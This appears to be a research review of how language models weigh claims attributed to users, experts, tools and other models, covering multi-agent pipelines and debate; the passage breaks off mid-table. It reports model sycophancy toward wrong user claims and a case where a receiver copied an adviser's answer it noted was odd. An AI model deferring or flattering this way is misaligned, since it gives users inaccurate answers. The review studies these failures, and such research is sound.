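Prompts often include a label for who gave the advice. "A professor says the answer is C" deserves more weight than "a friend says the answer is C" if professors are more often right about such questions. Most experiments on these labels attach several of them to the same answer, so no label goes with better answers within the experiment. The model receiving the advice has no information about this and has to rely on what the label usually means. Responding to the label may therefore be reasonable even when the answer is wrong.

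### One wrong claim from different sources

In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested four recent commercial models: GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. They took MMLU-Pro questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in which a source endorsed the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. The sentence gave no reasons, and the models replied with only a letter. Few of the sources were machines, so the experiment shows how models respond to source labels in general, not how they treat one another's reasoning.

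The same wrong option came from the user ("I believe the answer is ..."), someone the user had asked, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model itself called. Every source swayed the models. Credible sources swayed them far more often than the user did, and the user swayed them more often than a third party without credentials. Tool results were especially influential, but most models were swayed nearly as often when the user merely reported a tool's result.

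Most of this ordering makes sense. Textbooks are more reliable than students, and a user's report of a lookup is almost as good as the lookup itself if the user is honest. The user's advantage over the third party is harder to justify, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar preference in arithmetic. All nine models tested adopted a wrong value more often when it was attributed to a tool than to a user. The tool's name hardly mattered, but a user's claim carried more weight when it described a computation. Calculators are more reliable than people, so the preference is reasonable if the label is true. But anyone who controls the text can write "the calculator returned 412", and the model can't check it.

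A stated accuracy is the most directly informative label. Shapira and colleagues described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the figure rose. How often they should have followed it depends on how much they doubted their own answers. Suppose a question has ten options and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. A 90% source names option A 90% of the time when A is right and about 1.1% of the time when B is right, so its answer multiplies the odds of A against B by 81. The factor is 9 for a 50% source and 2.25 for a 20% source.

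If a receiver gives B a 90% chance of being right and A a 5% chance, the odds are 18 to 1 in favor of B. It should switch to A if the 90% source says A, even though the claim is always wrong in this experiment, and keep B in the other two cases.

Shapira and colleagues also had the user and another source endorse different wrong options in the same prompt. When the models changed their answers, they sided with whichever source seemed more trustworthy, often by a large margin, so they gave the user's opinion no special priority over better evidence.

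### Whether the user can see the answer

If a model agrees with a user to win approval, it should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount either way.

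Models that ignored these instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked whether the models had taken them into account. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a second task in which one option earned points only if the user received the response.

The result is evidence against deliberate flattery, but it doesn't rule out training on human approval as the cause. A model rewarded for agreeing during such training could have learned to agree by habit, regardless of who is watching. Shapira and colleagues think sycophancy is a failure of *in-context updating*, the generally useful process by which models revise answers in response to new information. On this view, the model treats the user's assertion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

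### The trade-off between deference and useful updating

If sycophancy is part of a useful process, a model that defers less to users may also learn less from good sources. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding questions each model had answered wrongly and pairing them with claims for the right answer, so that half of all claims were right.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% for Opus and 98% for Sonnet. Opus would do much better than Sonnet on a test of sycophancy alone, but it did not accept corrections from the trustworthy source that it should have accepted.

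Which model does better depends on who supplies the claims. Suppose each model gets 80% of questions right alone, credible sources are right 90% of the time and users 50%, and a model is equally likely to follow right and wrong claims. These accuracies are invented, but the rates at which the models follow claims are measured.

| Who makes the claim | Opus 5 ends up right | Sonnet 5 ends up right |
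|---|---|---|
| Credible source, 90% accurate | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| User, 50% accurate | 73.7% | 56.6% |

Sonnet gains more from good sources but also loses more to bad ones, so with these numbers it does better overall only if credible sources make more than about 70% of the claims.

The measured averages don't show that the models could tell right claims from wrong ones. Half the claims were right, so a model that followed them at random would have gotten half its answers right no matter how often it followed them.

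The difference between Opus and Sonnet could also come from how sure each model is of its first answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore tried to make individual models less sycophantic, using instructions that mentioned only the user, such as telling the model to treat the user's claims as "hypotheses to evaluate". The models then also followed credible sources less. Among the commercial models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87.

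### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviors can rise and fall together without sharing a mechanism, so Shapira and colleagues looked for a shared one in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They set 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero, choosing those weights using only examples in which a model had given in to a user.

The method estimates how setting a weight *w* to zero would change the model's loss on a given response. The loss is higher when the model finds the response less likely. The estimate is

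change in loss ≈ −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

A large positive value means removing the weight should make the response less likely. The researchers averaged this estimate over 512 sycophantic responses. They kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and removed the highest-scoring weights among the rest.

On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on most tests of general ability changed little.

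The altered models also responded less to reliable sources, which had not been used to choose the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source named the right answer, the shift in log-odds toward that answer was 53% smaller. When Llama was right and the source named a wrong answer, the shift was 40% smaller, so the intervention weakened useful updating more than harmful updating. In Qwen the reductions were 25% and 36%, which is a better result, but the intervention still weakened useful updating.

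Shapira and colleagues then chose weights again, using only examples with reliable sources. The new set shared 30% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 39% in Llama. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, the overlap was 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while weights chosen for factual recall overlapped by about 1%. The two behaviors therefore depend on only some of the same weights, so training may be able to reduce one and spare the other.

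In one group of test prompts in this experiment, the user claimed to have reasons but gave no real ones. For example, a user might write that "the relevant principle points to" an option without naming the principle. Qwen gave in to 72.1% of these challenges, compared with 38.1% of challenges in which the user claimed no reasons. Llama gave in to most challenges of both kinds. An instruction to check whether the user was right cut Llama's rate from 84.7% to 25.1% when the user claimed no reasons, but only from 89.7% to 79.2% when the user claimed to have them.

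### Experts, friends and other models

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) compared human and model advisers directly. Four models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered yes-or-no questions after reading a sentence such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." Other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models. The advisers gave no reasons, and their answer was right half the time under each label.

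The models gave the same wrong answer to a reading comprehension question 36.5% of the time when nine experts gave it, compared with 16.0% when nine other models did. The models already got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong without advice, so the other models' agreement added little. Experts also had much more influence than other models on questions that needed several steps of reasoning (39.0% against 15.5%) and on moral judgments (63.9% against 38.7%). Friends had about as much influence as other models.

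In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. Receivers seldom changed their own answer. When they did, and the person was described as an expert, they moved toward the expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the person was described as a friend, they moved toward the friend in only 28% to 40% of cases and toward the other model in the rest.

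In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) seem to find the opposite preference. They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer alone. Seven scripted peers, each given a label in the prompt, then named the same wrong option without giving reasons. The table shows how often the models adopted that option when they had to answer immediately and when they reasoned in writing.

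| How the prompt describes the seven peers | Immediate answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| AI assistants, like the receiver | 17.4% | 8.1% |
| Human participants | 11.8% | 7.4% |
| Models of the receiver's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT models, a different family | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The receiver's own color group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other color group | 4.2% | 4.8% |
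| Safety-certified, like the receiver | 23.5% | not tested |
| Safety-certified, receiver's status not given | 19.6% | not tested |
| Not certified, receiver's status not given | 6.2% | not tested |

The difference between human participants and unlabeled peers could be chance, as could the increase for the receiver's own family.

The two studies are probably measuring different things. Bajaj and Tiganj's experts are presented as likely to know the answer, whereas Soffer and colleagues' human participants have no stated expertise. Soffer and colleagues also told the receiver that it was an AI assistant like some of its peers, which makes group membership part of the test. The results fit a single ordering in which receivers give experts more weight than other models, and give other models the same weight as people of no stated expertise, or slightly more. The preference for a language model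 over a friend in Bajaj and Tiganj's second experiment also fits this ordering. A proper test would vary the adviser's expertise separately from whether the adviser is human, by giving the same receivers advice from human experts, human novices, expert models and ordinary models.

The labels differ in how much evidence they give about accuracy. Expertise usually makes an adviser more accurate, so following experts more is sensible even though these experts were right only half the time. The AI label is ambiguous evidence because models may know more science than a typical participant but tend to share mistakes. Seven models that agree therefore deserve less weight than seven equally accurate people who agree. Membership in the receiver's own model family is almost no evidence of accuracy, because Chen found nearly the same error correlation within developers as across them.

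A safety certificate describes a system's behavior, not its competence in chemistry. It might still justify some extra trust, because an uncertified system could mislead on purpose. The color groups carry no information, since the prompt assigned them without explanation. Yet the receivers adopted the wrong answer about four times as often from advisers of their own color as from advisers of the other. This is the clearest evidence that uninformative labels influence models.

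Written reasoning removed most of these differences, but color still had a small effect. All 12 models are small or fairly old, and the percentages for immediate answers probably overstate how much such labels affect current reasoning models.

### An expert label on another model's argument

The experiments so far give the receiving model only answers, not reasoning. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) comes closest to having one model read another's reasoning. The receiving models answered yes-or-no questions about medical abstracts, scientific claims and contracts, with the relevant text in the prompt. Tang and Lin then told them that either "another assistant" or an assistant specialized in the field disagreed.

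In the main experiment, the other assistant gave no reasons. The specialist label made GPT-4o mini change its answer 6.9 percentage points more often and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 2.6 points more often, with no clear effect on accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer less often and became 2.4 points more accurate.

Tang and Lin give an exact condition for when changing answers helps. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *h* the rate of harmful revision and *b* the rate of beneficial revision, accuracy rises only if

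b / h > a / (1 − a)

A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and abandons 2% of those answers loses 18 correct answers. To improve its score, it has to correct more than 18 of its 100 wrong answers, so it must abandon wrong answers more than nine times as readily as right ones. Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 met this condition when the specialist disagreed.

The condition is hard to meet partly because the other assistant always disagrees with the receiver. It is right only when the receiver is wrong, so if the receiver is 90% accurate, the other assistant is 10% accurate, which is worse than any real specialist. The losses show that deferring to an assistant that always disagrees lowers accuracy, and a receiver that trusted the label could not have foreseen them.

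To better isolate the label's effect, Tang and Lin gave both assistants the same two-sentence argument and changed only the description of the assistant. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still changed their answers more often when the assistant was labelled a specialist, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. For four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average increase was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3). These requests did not show the receiving model its first answer as an earlier turn, so they test how the label affects a decision, not whether a model stands by an earlier answer.

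A small effect is about what one would want here, since the receiver can check the argument against the text.

### Human and machine forecasts

Labels can also affect how a model combines numbers. In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had GPT-4 merge two predictions, and the prompt labeled the source of each as human, machine learning or unknown. Each round, GPT-4 also saw how both predictors had done in the previous round. Neither predictor gave reasons. Each prediction's weight was its share of influence on the final number, from 0 to 100.

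After adjusting for the previous error, a prediction labeled human received 1.5 points less weight than one from an unknown source when both predictors were fairly inaccurate, and 1.2 points less when both were fairly accurate. The machine label made no significant difference. These estimates may understate the effect of the human label, because the two weights in a pair always add up to 100, so two predictions with the same label average 50 whatever the label is.

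Even so, the penalty was small. In the less accurate setting, it was about as large as the penalty for five extra units of error in the previous round. The paper also concludes that GPT-4 punished human errors more severely than machine errors, but its own estimates don't support this. Each extra unit of error reduced the weight of a labeled source slightly more than that of an unknown one. The difference was 0.063 points for humans and 0.075 for machines.

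With no other information, GPT-4 could reasonably give less weight to a predictor labelled human, since statistical models often forecast better than people. It did have each predictor's latest result, but one round is little evidence, so the label may still have been informative.

GPT-4's reports of whom it trusted did not reliably match these weights. In the less accurate setting, it gave human predictions less weight without reporting significantly less trust in them. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) also compares the trust models report with the choices they make. In its first study, models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on 27 tasks, from estimating air traffic to recommending music.

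Satla and Nagaraj also found that attribution affected models' ratings of an answer but not their decisions about it. Across 40 model versions, the same answer scored 0.105 points higher on a seven-point reliability scale when the prompt attributed it to the model itself rather than to another assistant. But when the answer was wrong and the models could correct it, all 34 versions in the matched comparison did so every time under either attribution. These errors were evidently easy to spot, so attribution might still matter for harder ones.

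### Advisers with something to gain

An adviser who knows the answer may have a reason not to give it. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take this into account. In the first experiment, two players estimated the difference between the number of blue and yellow dots in pictures, and the second player had the harder pictures. The second player then either received advice from the first player or "spied" the first player's actual answer. The same model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both roles.

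Both models, like people, moved further toward answers they spied on than toward advice. They also moved further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing. This is sensible, because a competitor can gain by giving bad advice but has no reason to falsify an answer it doesn't expect anyone to see.

With written reasoning, the models usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, while people moved about 35%. Wu and colleagues see this as excessive trust, but it may be reasonable, since the other player had easier pictures and the models' own first answers were right only 18% to 44% of the time.

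Their second experiment used a model of how a rational listener should treat a recommendation. The adviser is assumed to care about

λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the adviser's own gain)

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish adviser to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Suppose that λ is 0.8 and that a bad product would cost the listener 10. If the adviser earns a commission of 30, recommending the product is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 30 = −2, so a recommendation is a good sign. With a commission of 50, the same sum is +2. The adviser would then recommend even the bad product, and the recommendation tells the listener little.

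The researchers described financial, property and medical decisions in which the adviser's incentive and relationship to the listener varied. They asked each language model how trustworthy the adviser was, how attractive the incentive was and how good the recommended option was. They then compared its rating of the option with what the rational model predicts from the other two ratings. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models. A high correlation means that a model's judgments are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show that the model judged the adviser correctly.

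The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were all below 0.2 on 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to at most 0.31. Wu and colleagues conclude that models lose track of motives in longer and messier text, and correlations were indeed lower for the longest messages than for the shortest.

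The material may explain part of the drop. Every message was a paid promotion, so incentives probably varied less than in the invented scenarios, and reduced variation by itself lowers a correlation. The messages also described the products, and a listener can reasonably use that information, but the rational model leaves it out.

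## A single handoff in a pipeline

Labels and scripted peers are easy to control, but in a working pipeline the adviser is a model that makes its own mistakes and includes its reasoning in its message, which the receiver can often check against source material. Gong and colleagues studied this situation in September 2026. Their adviser, GPT-4o mini, wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. Five receivers then read the message and gave a final answer: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, Qwen3.6-Plus and another copy of GPT-4o mini.

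The questions came from five benchmarks. BIRD requires writing database queries, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages, and DROP requires counting and calculating from a passage. The adviser's error rate ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD. Each receiver answered every question with and without the message, and with and without its own evidence (the passages or the database layout). The evidence always contained what the receiver needed, which a real search system can't guarantee.

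The message helped receivers without evidence a great deal, because they could answer few questions alone. For receivers with evidence, the message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 3.3). That average combines large gains and large losses. GPT-4o mini gained 21.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the adviser was usually right, while GLM-5 lost 12.7 points on BIRD, where the adviser was usually wrong.

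### Right answers that receivers gave up

In 2,667 cases, receivers with evidence could answer correctly without the message. When given the message, they answered incorrectly in 297 of those cases (11.1%). The highest rate for any receiver on any benchmark was 32%, for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD (24 of 75).

Incorrect messages almost certainly change a larger share of right answers than the 32% given in the paper's abstract, because the 75 questions behind that figure include some that the adviser also got right. On BIRD, the adviser got 17 questions wrong that GPT-4o mini got right without the message. With the message, GPT-4o mini got 11 of those 17 wrong.

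Gong and colleagues checked 82 of the harmful revisions, most of them from HotpotQA. In 77 (94%), the receiver gave the adviser's specific wrong answer, so these were cases of substitution. The researchers estimated that chance would produce a match about 20% of the time, assuming five plausible wrong answers per question. That estimate is probably too low, since models often make the same mistakes. But 94% is also far above the 60% agreement that Kim, Garg and colleagues found on four-option questions. The check did not cover database queries, where harmful revisions were most common.

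### What the controls rule out

Gong and colleagues tested whether messages distract the receiver regardless of what they conclude, or merely repeat what the evidence already shows. They had another model rewrite the messages so that wrong conclusions became right and right ones became wrong, and kept the receiver's evidence the same. On HotpotQA, correcting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy by 22.7 points, and corrupting a right one lowered it by 35.9. Accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark tested. Neither distraction nor redundancy would produce this pattern. However, the rewrites kept only 60% to 73% of the original wording, so the reasons changed along with the conclusion.

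To test the effect of the conclusion alone, the researchers made a smaller edit to messages with right answers, changing only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On MuSiQue, the edit made GPT-4o mini give wrong answers to 12 of 48 questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, the figures were 9 of 81 and 10 of 80. These four results were statistically significant, but Kimi K2.6 changed few answers on any benchmark. A wrong conclusion can therefore mislead some receivers even when the reasoning before it is sound, as in Garcia's experiments with altered last lines.

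On BIRD's database queries, the edited conclusions changed only one answer across all three receivers, although the adviser's natural mistakes did the most damage there. The adviser's analysis supports its natural mistakes but contradicts the edited conclusions, so the receivers misled by natural mistakes were probably following the faulty analysis as well as the faulty query.

Alternatively, receivers may defer to the adviser because the prompt calls it a teammate. The table shows how often three receivers gave up a right answer on HotpotQA when the same wrong message came with different descriptions.

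| What the prompt contained | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 0 of 70 |
| A teammate's draft | 17 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| An unverified tool's draft | 16 of 64 | 8 of 64 | 3 of 70 |
| A draft with no stated source | 18 of 64 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 70 |
| A teammate's draft and an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 16 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 4 of 70 |

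None of the differences between descriptions was significant, so the word "teammate" doesn't explain the effect. This is compatible with the earlier finding that receivers follow experts more, because none of these descriptions included a claim of expertise. Neither the word "unverified" nor the instruction to prioritize the evidence clearly helped, which is more worrying.

The control with an equal number of calls, described earlier for BIRD, rules out the possibility that receivers change their answers just because they get a second look. Of 400 HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o mini answered 14 correctly only with the adviser's message and 34 correctly only without it, and the adviser was wrong on all 34.

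Finally, a receiver might give the message too much weight because it reads the message before forming its own view. Gong and colleagues therefore had receivers answer from the evidence before reading the message. On the four benchmarks other than BIRD, this didn't protect them from wrong messages. The result rules out reading order as the sole cause, but it is weaker evidence about whether having its own answer helps a receiver. The published review prompt refers to "your original answer" without including it, so the receiver couldn't see that answer unless it remained in an earlier turn. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, models held on to their earlier answer because they could see it.

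### Reasoning before the final answer

Asking receivers to reason step by step was an unreliable defense. On HotpotQA, it raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 gave up right answers from 15% to 32% and made little difference to the other three models tested, though none of these changes was statistically significant. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 followed the adviser's mistake on 10 of 11 comparable questions without written reasoning and on 5 with it, while GPT-4o mini followed it on all 9 of its questions either way.

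Reasoning helped much more against errors that the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut how often DeepSeek-V3.2 followed planted errors from 45% to 9%, and how often Kimi K2.6 did from 15% to 1%. A developer who tests a pipeline only with planted errors could therefore overestimate how much reasoning protects it from mistakes that models make on their own.

When GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 followed a natural mistake, they usually wrote no real reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 did write some, and nearly always cited relevant evidence before giving the adviser's wrong answer. One question was whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the United States. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut, and that the adviser "oddly picks Wayne Wang". It then chose Wang "for consistency" with the adviser.

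Some of the published examples are less clear. One asks for the larger area whose most populated island contains the Church of the Guanche People. The reference answer is Macaronesia, and Kimi K2.6 switched to the adviser's answer, the Canary Islands. The church is on Tenerife, the most populated island in both. The 297 harmful revisions may therefore include some changes from one defensible answer to another.

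### When a message pays

Tang and Lin's condition for when changing answers helps can also be stated for messages. If a receiver is right alone with probability *r*, and *h* and *b* are its harmful and beneficial revision rates, its accuracy with the message is

r(1 − h) + (1 − r)b

The message pays if this is greater than *r*, which requires

b > h·r / (1 − r)

If *h* is 0.111, the overall rate in Gong and colleagues' experiment, and the receiver is right 80% of the time alone, *b* must exceed 0.444. If the receiver is right 95% of the time alone, *b* must exceed 2.1, which is impossible because *b* is a share and cannot be greater than 1. At this harmful revision rate, no message can help a receiver that is right more than 90% of the time alone.

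The measured rates show how much the outcome varies. In the table, the required rate is the beneficial revision rate at which the message would not change accuracy.

| Receiver and benchmark | Right alone | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Required beneficial rate | Right with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.8% | 1.5% | 54.7% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, BIRD | 38.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 40.0% |
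| Kimi K2.6, BIRD | 50.0% | 32.0% | 8.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| GLM-5, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 5.7% | 8.3% | 41.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, HotpotQA | 90.0% | 8.3% | 0% | 75.0% | 82.5% |

GLM-5 became less accurate on HotpotQA despite its higher beneficial rate, because it had 176 right answers to lose and only 24 wrong ones to correct.

Equivalently, the message helps on balance if *r* is below b/(h + b). In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive b/(h + b) as the accuracy that a model approaches when it repeatedly revises its own answers. They build on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which separated how often a model keeps right answers from how often it corrects wrong ones. Their predictions closely matched five rounds of self-correction, but they did not test messages from other models.

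For messages, these calculations are only illustrations, because *h* and *b* depend on the adviser's accuracy. A better adviser gives the receiver fewer wrong answers to copy and more right ones. Messages from an adviser that was right 50% of the time lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy on HotpotQA by 5.7 points. Messages from GPT-5.4, which was right 84.5% of the time, raised it by 2.3 points, although the confidence interval (−1.1 to 5.9) includes zero. A developer therefore has to measure both rates again after changing either model.

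### Removing messages selectively

If a receiver can't ignore bad messages, the system could try to remove them before the receiver reads them. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removal by separating the questions the adviser got wrong from those it got right.

When the adviser was wrong, removing its message raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD, but by only 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains were limited because GPT-4o mini often couldn't answer these questions alone either. When the adviser was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 20.7 points on BIRD and 25.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

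Selective removal therefore needs a detector that picks out wrong messages. Its *precision*, *p*, is the share of the messages it flags that really are wrong. On flagged questions, removal changes average accuracy by

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

This is positive if *p* exceeds loss / (gain + loss). On BIRD, the break-even precision is 20.7 / 31.6, or about 66%. The same calculation gives 94% for 2WikiMultihopQA, so the loss from removing one right message there equals the gain from removing about 15 wrong ones.

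The researchers also tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read each message along with the receiver's evidence. The table's loss and break-even precision for MuSiQue are calculated from the paper's averages over all its questions.

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's error rate | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Gain from removing a wrong message (points) | 10.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
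| Loss from removing a right message (points) | 20.7 | 18.9 | 25.4 |
| Break-even precision | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision | 92% | 81% | 35% |
| Accuracy before and after removing flagged messages | 40.0% → 46.0% | 53.9% → 55.3% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

The changes in accuracy are uncertain, but their directions match the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision on 2WikiMultihopQA is low largely because the adviser was rarely wrong. Gemini caught seven of the 16 wrong messages and wrongly flagged 13 of the 104 right ones. To reach 94% precision while catching the same seven, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 right messages. Removing messages is therefore hardest to justify when the adviser is good, because there are few wrong messages to find and much to lose by removing right ones.

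Passing the flagged questions to a different model, without the message, worked better on all three benchmarks. Much of that gain reflects the replacement's ability. But on the BIRD questions that the adviser got wrong, GPT-4.1 mini scored 17.4 points higher than the original receiver, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. The original receiver was a copy of the adviser, so it probably tended to fail on the same questions.

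A message with a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning. When Kimi K2.6 advised GPT-4o mini on MuSiQue, its wrong messages lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on questions GPT-4o mini could answer alone, but raised accuracy by 19.1 points on questions it couldn't. In most cases where a wrong message helped, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi K2.6's reasoning. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) reports a similar benefit for Gemma when it combined messages from several solvers. Even a filter that identified every wrong answer would therefore remove some helpful messages.

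Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, base the decision to use a helper's message on the receiver's confidence, without judging the message itself. Their system checks how much probability the receiver gives its preferred answer. If this is above a threshold, the receiver answers alone and the helper doesn't write a message. The researchers choose the threshold with a statistical test designed to ensure that skipping the message changes at most 5% of the affected answers.

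In four settings where messages helped, the system skipped 59% to 80% of them and kept an estimated 76% to 95% of the gain. In a three-agent system, it skipped the verifier on 39.9% of questions and kept 12.55 of the 12.80 points that the verifier added. This fits the break-even condition, since a message can add little when the receiver is already likely to be right. But on GSM8K, the receiver's confidence barely predicted which answers the message would change, and no threshold passed the test.

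The method is meant to save time. It preserves the answers the full system would have given, including most of its mistakes, so it doesn't address substitution directly. In the main experiments, the helpers also supplied only background knowledge and were told not to answer the question, so the receivers had no answer to copy.

### Longer chains

In a longer chain, several receivers each have a chance to catch an error. Whether they do seems to depend heavily on whether they have evidence of their own.

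Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents. The first extracts figures from company filings, and the others, working without the filings, calculate changes, write a report and review it. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. Without checks, 60.7% of them remained at the end, compared with 58.4% when an automatic check followed the last agent and 16.2% when one followed every agent. This comparison is biased toward early checks, because the final check could not correct the errors it found. In a more direct test of why early checks help, GPT-4o, without access to the right figures, noticed 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, the agents had used a wrong cost figure to calculate a growth rate and had written a plausible explanation for it.

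Longer chains don't always make errors worse. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), each model read the original question and all earlier responses. Over three models, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, partly because later models deleted claims. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The researchers used their own automatic scoring method, so this is weaker evidence than a count of right answers.

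*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares an error given to one agent with the same kind of error given to all of them, using HotpotQA questions, three Qwen models and six ways of connecting the agents. An error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average, while an error in the shared input lowered it by 16 to 27. Agents with clean inputs can apparently stop many errors that start with another agent, but when all of them have read the same false statement, none has a clean source to check it against.

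Even a model with good evidence may only partly correct a view it inherits from another model. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, three models in turn judged whether Taiwanese politicians should be recalled, using the same official evidence. Ten slanted social media comments, shown only to the first model, shifted its position by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. The shift was 0.105 in the second model and 0.078 in the third. When a model received a position that differed from the one it reached on the evidence alone, it kept the inherited position in 58% of cases.

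Much of this influence came from the reasons. On average, later models ended up 0.097 away from their own reading of the evidence when they received both a position and reasons, 0.067 away when they received only reasons, and 0.021 away when they received only a position and a confidence score. The experiment shows that removing the slanted comments from later prompts doesn't remove their effect, because the first model's reasons can pass it on without repeating the comments' claims. It can't show that the models gave the reasons too much weight, because these political questions have no agreed answer.

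## Debate and repeated exchange

Messages in a pipeline travel in one direction, but in a debate every model both gives and receives advice, and the exchange can continue for several rounds. Most experiments use a version of a procedure that Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which the models answer separately, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The prompt in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tells each model to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice". After one or more such rounds, the system takes a majority vote on the latest answers.

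The system could also hold the vote right after the first answers, so debate is worthwhile only if the extra rounds improve on that vote. Suppose five models answer a two-option question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 68% of the time, but there is a 99% chance that at least one model is right. If right answers came with arguments that the other models could check, a single right model could lead the other four to correct their answers, and debate could approach 99% accuracy. A vote can't do this because it counts every answer equally, regardless of the argument behind it. But bad arguments can spread too, and if every model simply joins the majority, debate gives the same result as the vote and uses more computation. Hao and colleagues report that *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that the initial vote explains much of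 the gain usually credited to debate.

### The same question with and without peers

Hao and colleagues' main experiment separates the effect of peers from the effect of answering twice. Of 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, the researchers followed up 1,040 on which their five copies of GPT-4o disagreed, and tested the resulting 5,200 answers under three conditions. In *self-reflection*, the control without peers, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. In the second condition, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third, it saw their reasoning as well.

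In self-reflection, where copies saw no peer answers, 37% of the answers changed. Hao and colleagues therefore count a change as peer influence only if the copy kept its answer in self-reflection but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. This happened to 960 of the 3,277 answers kept in self-reflection, or 29.3% (95% confidence interval 27.5% to 31.2%). Some of these changes may still be random, because a copy that kept its answer in one self-reflection run might have changed it in another.

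Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 answers stayed the same after self-reflection and after the copy saw the peers' answers without their reasoning, but changed to a peer's answer when the copy read the reasoning. Of those, 146 became right, 166 became wrong, and 175 stayed wrong.

| What the copies saw | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
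|---|---|---|---|
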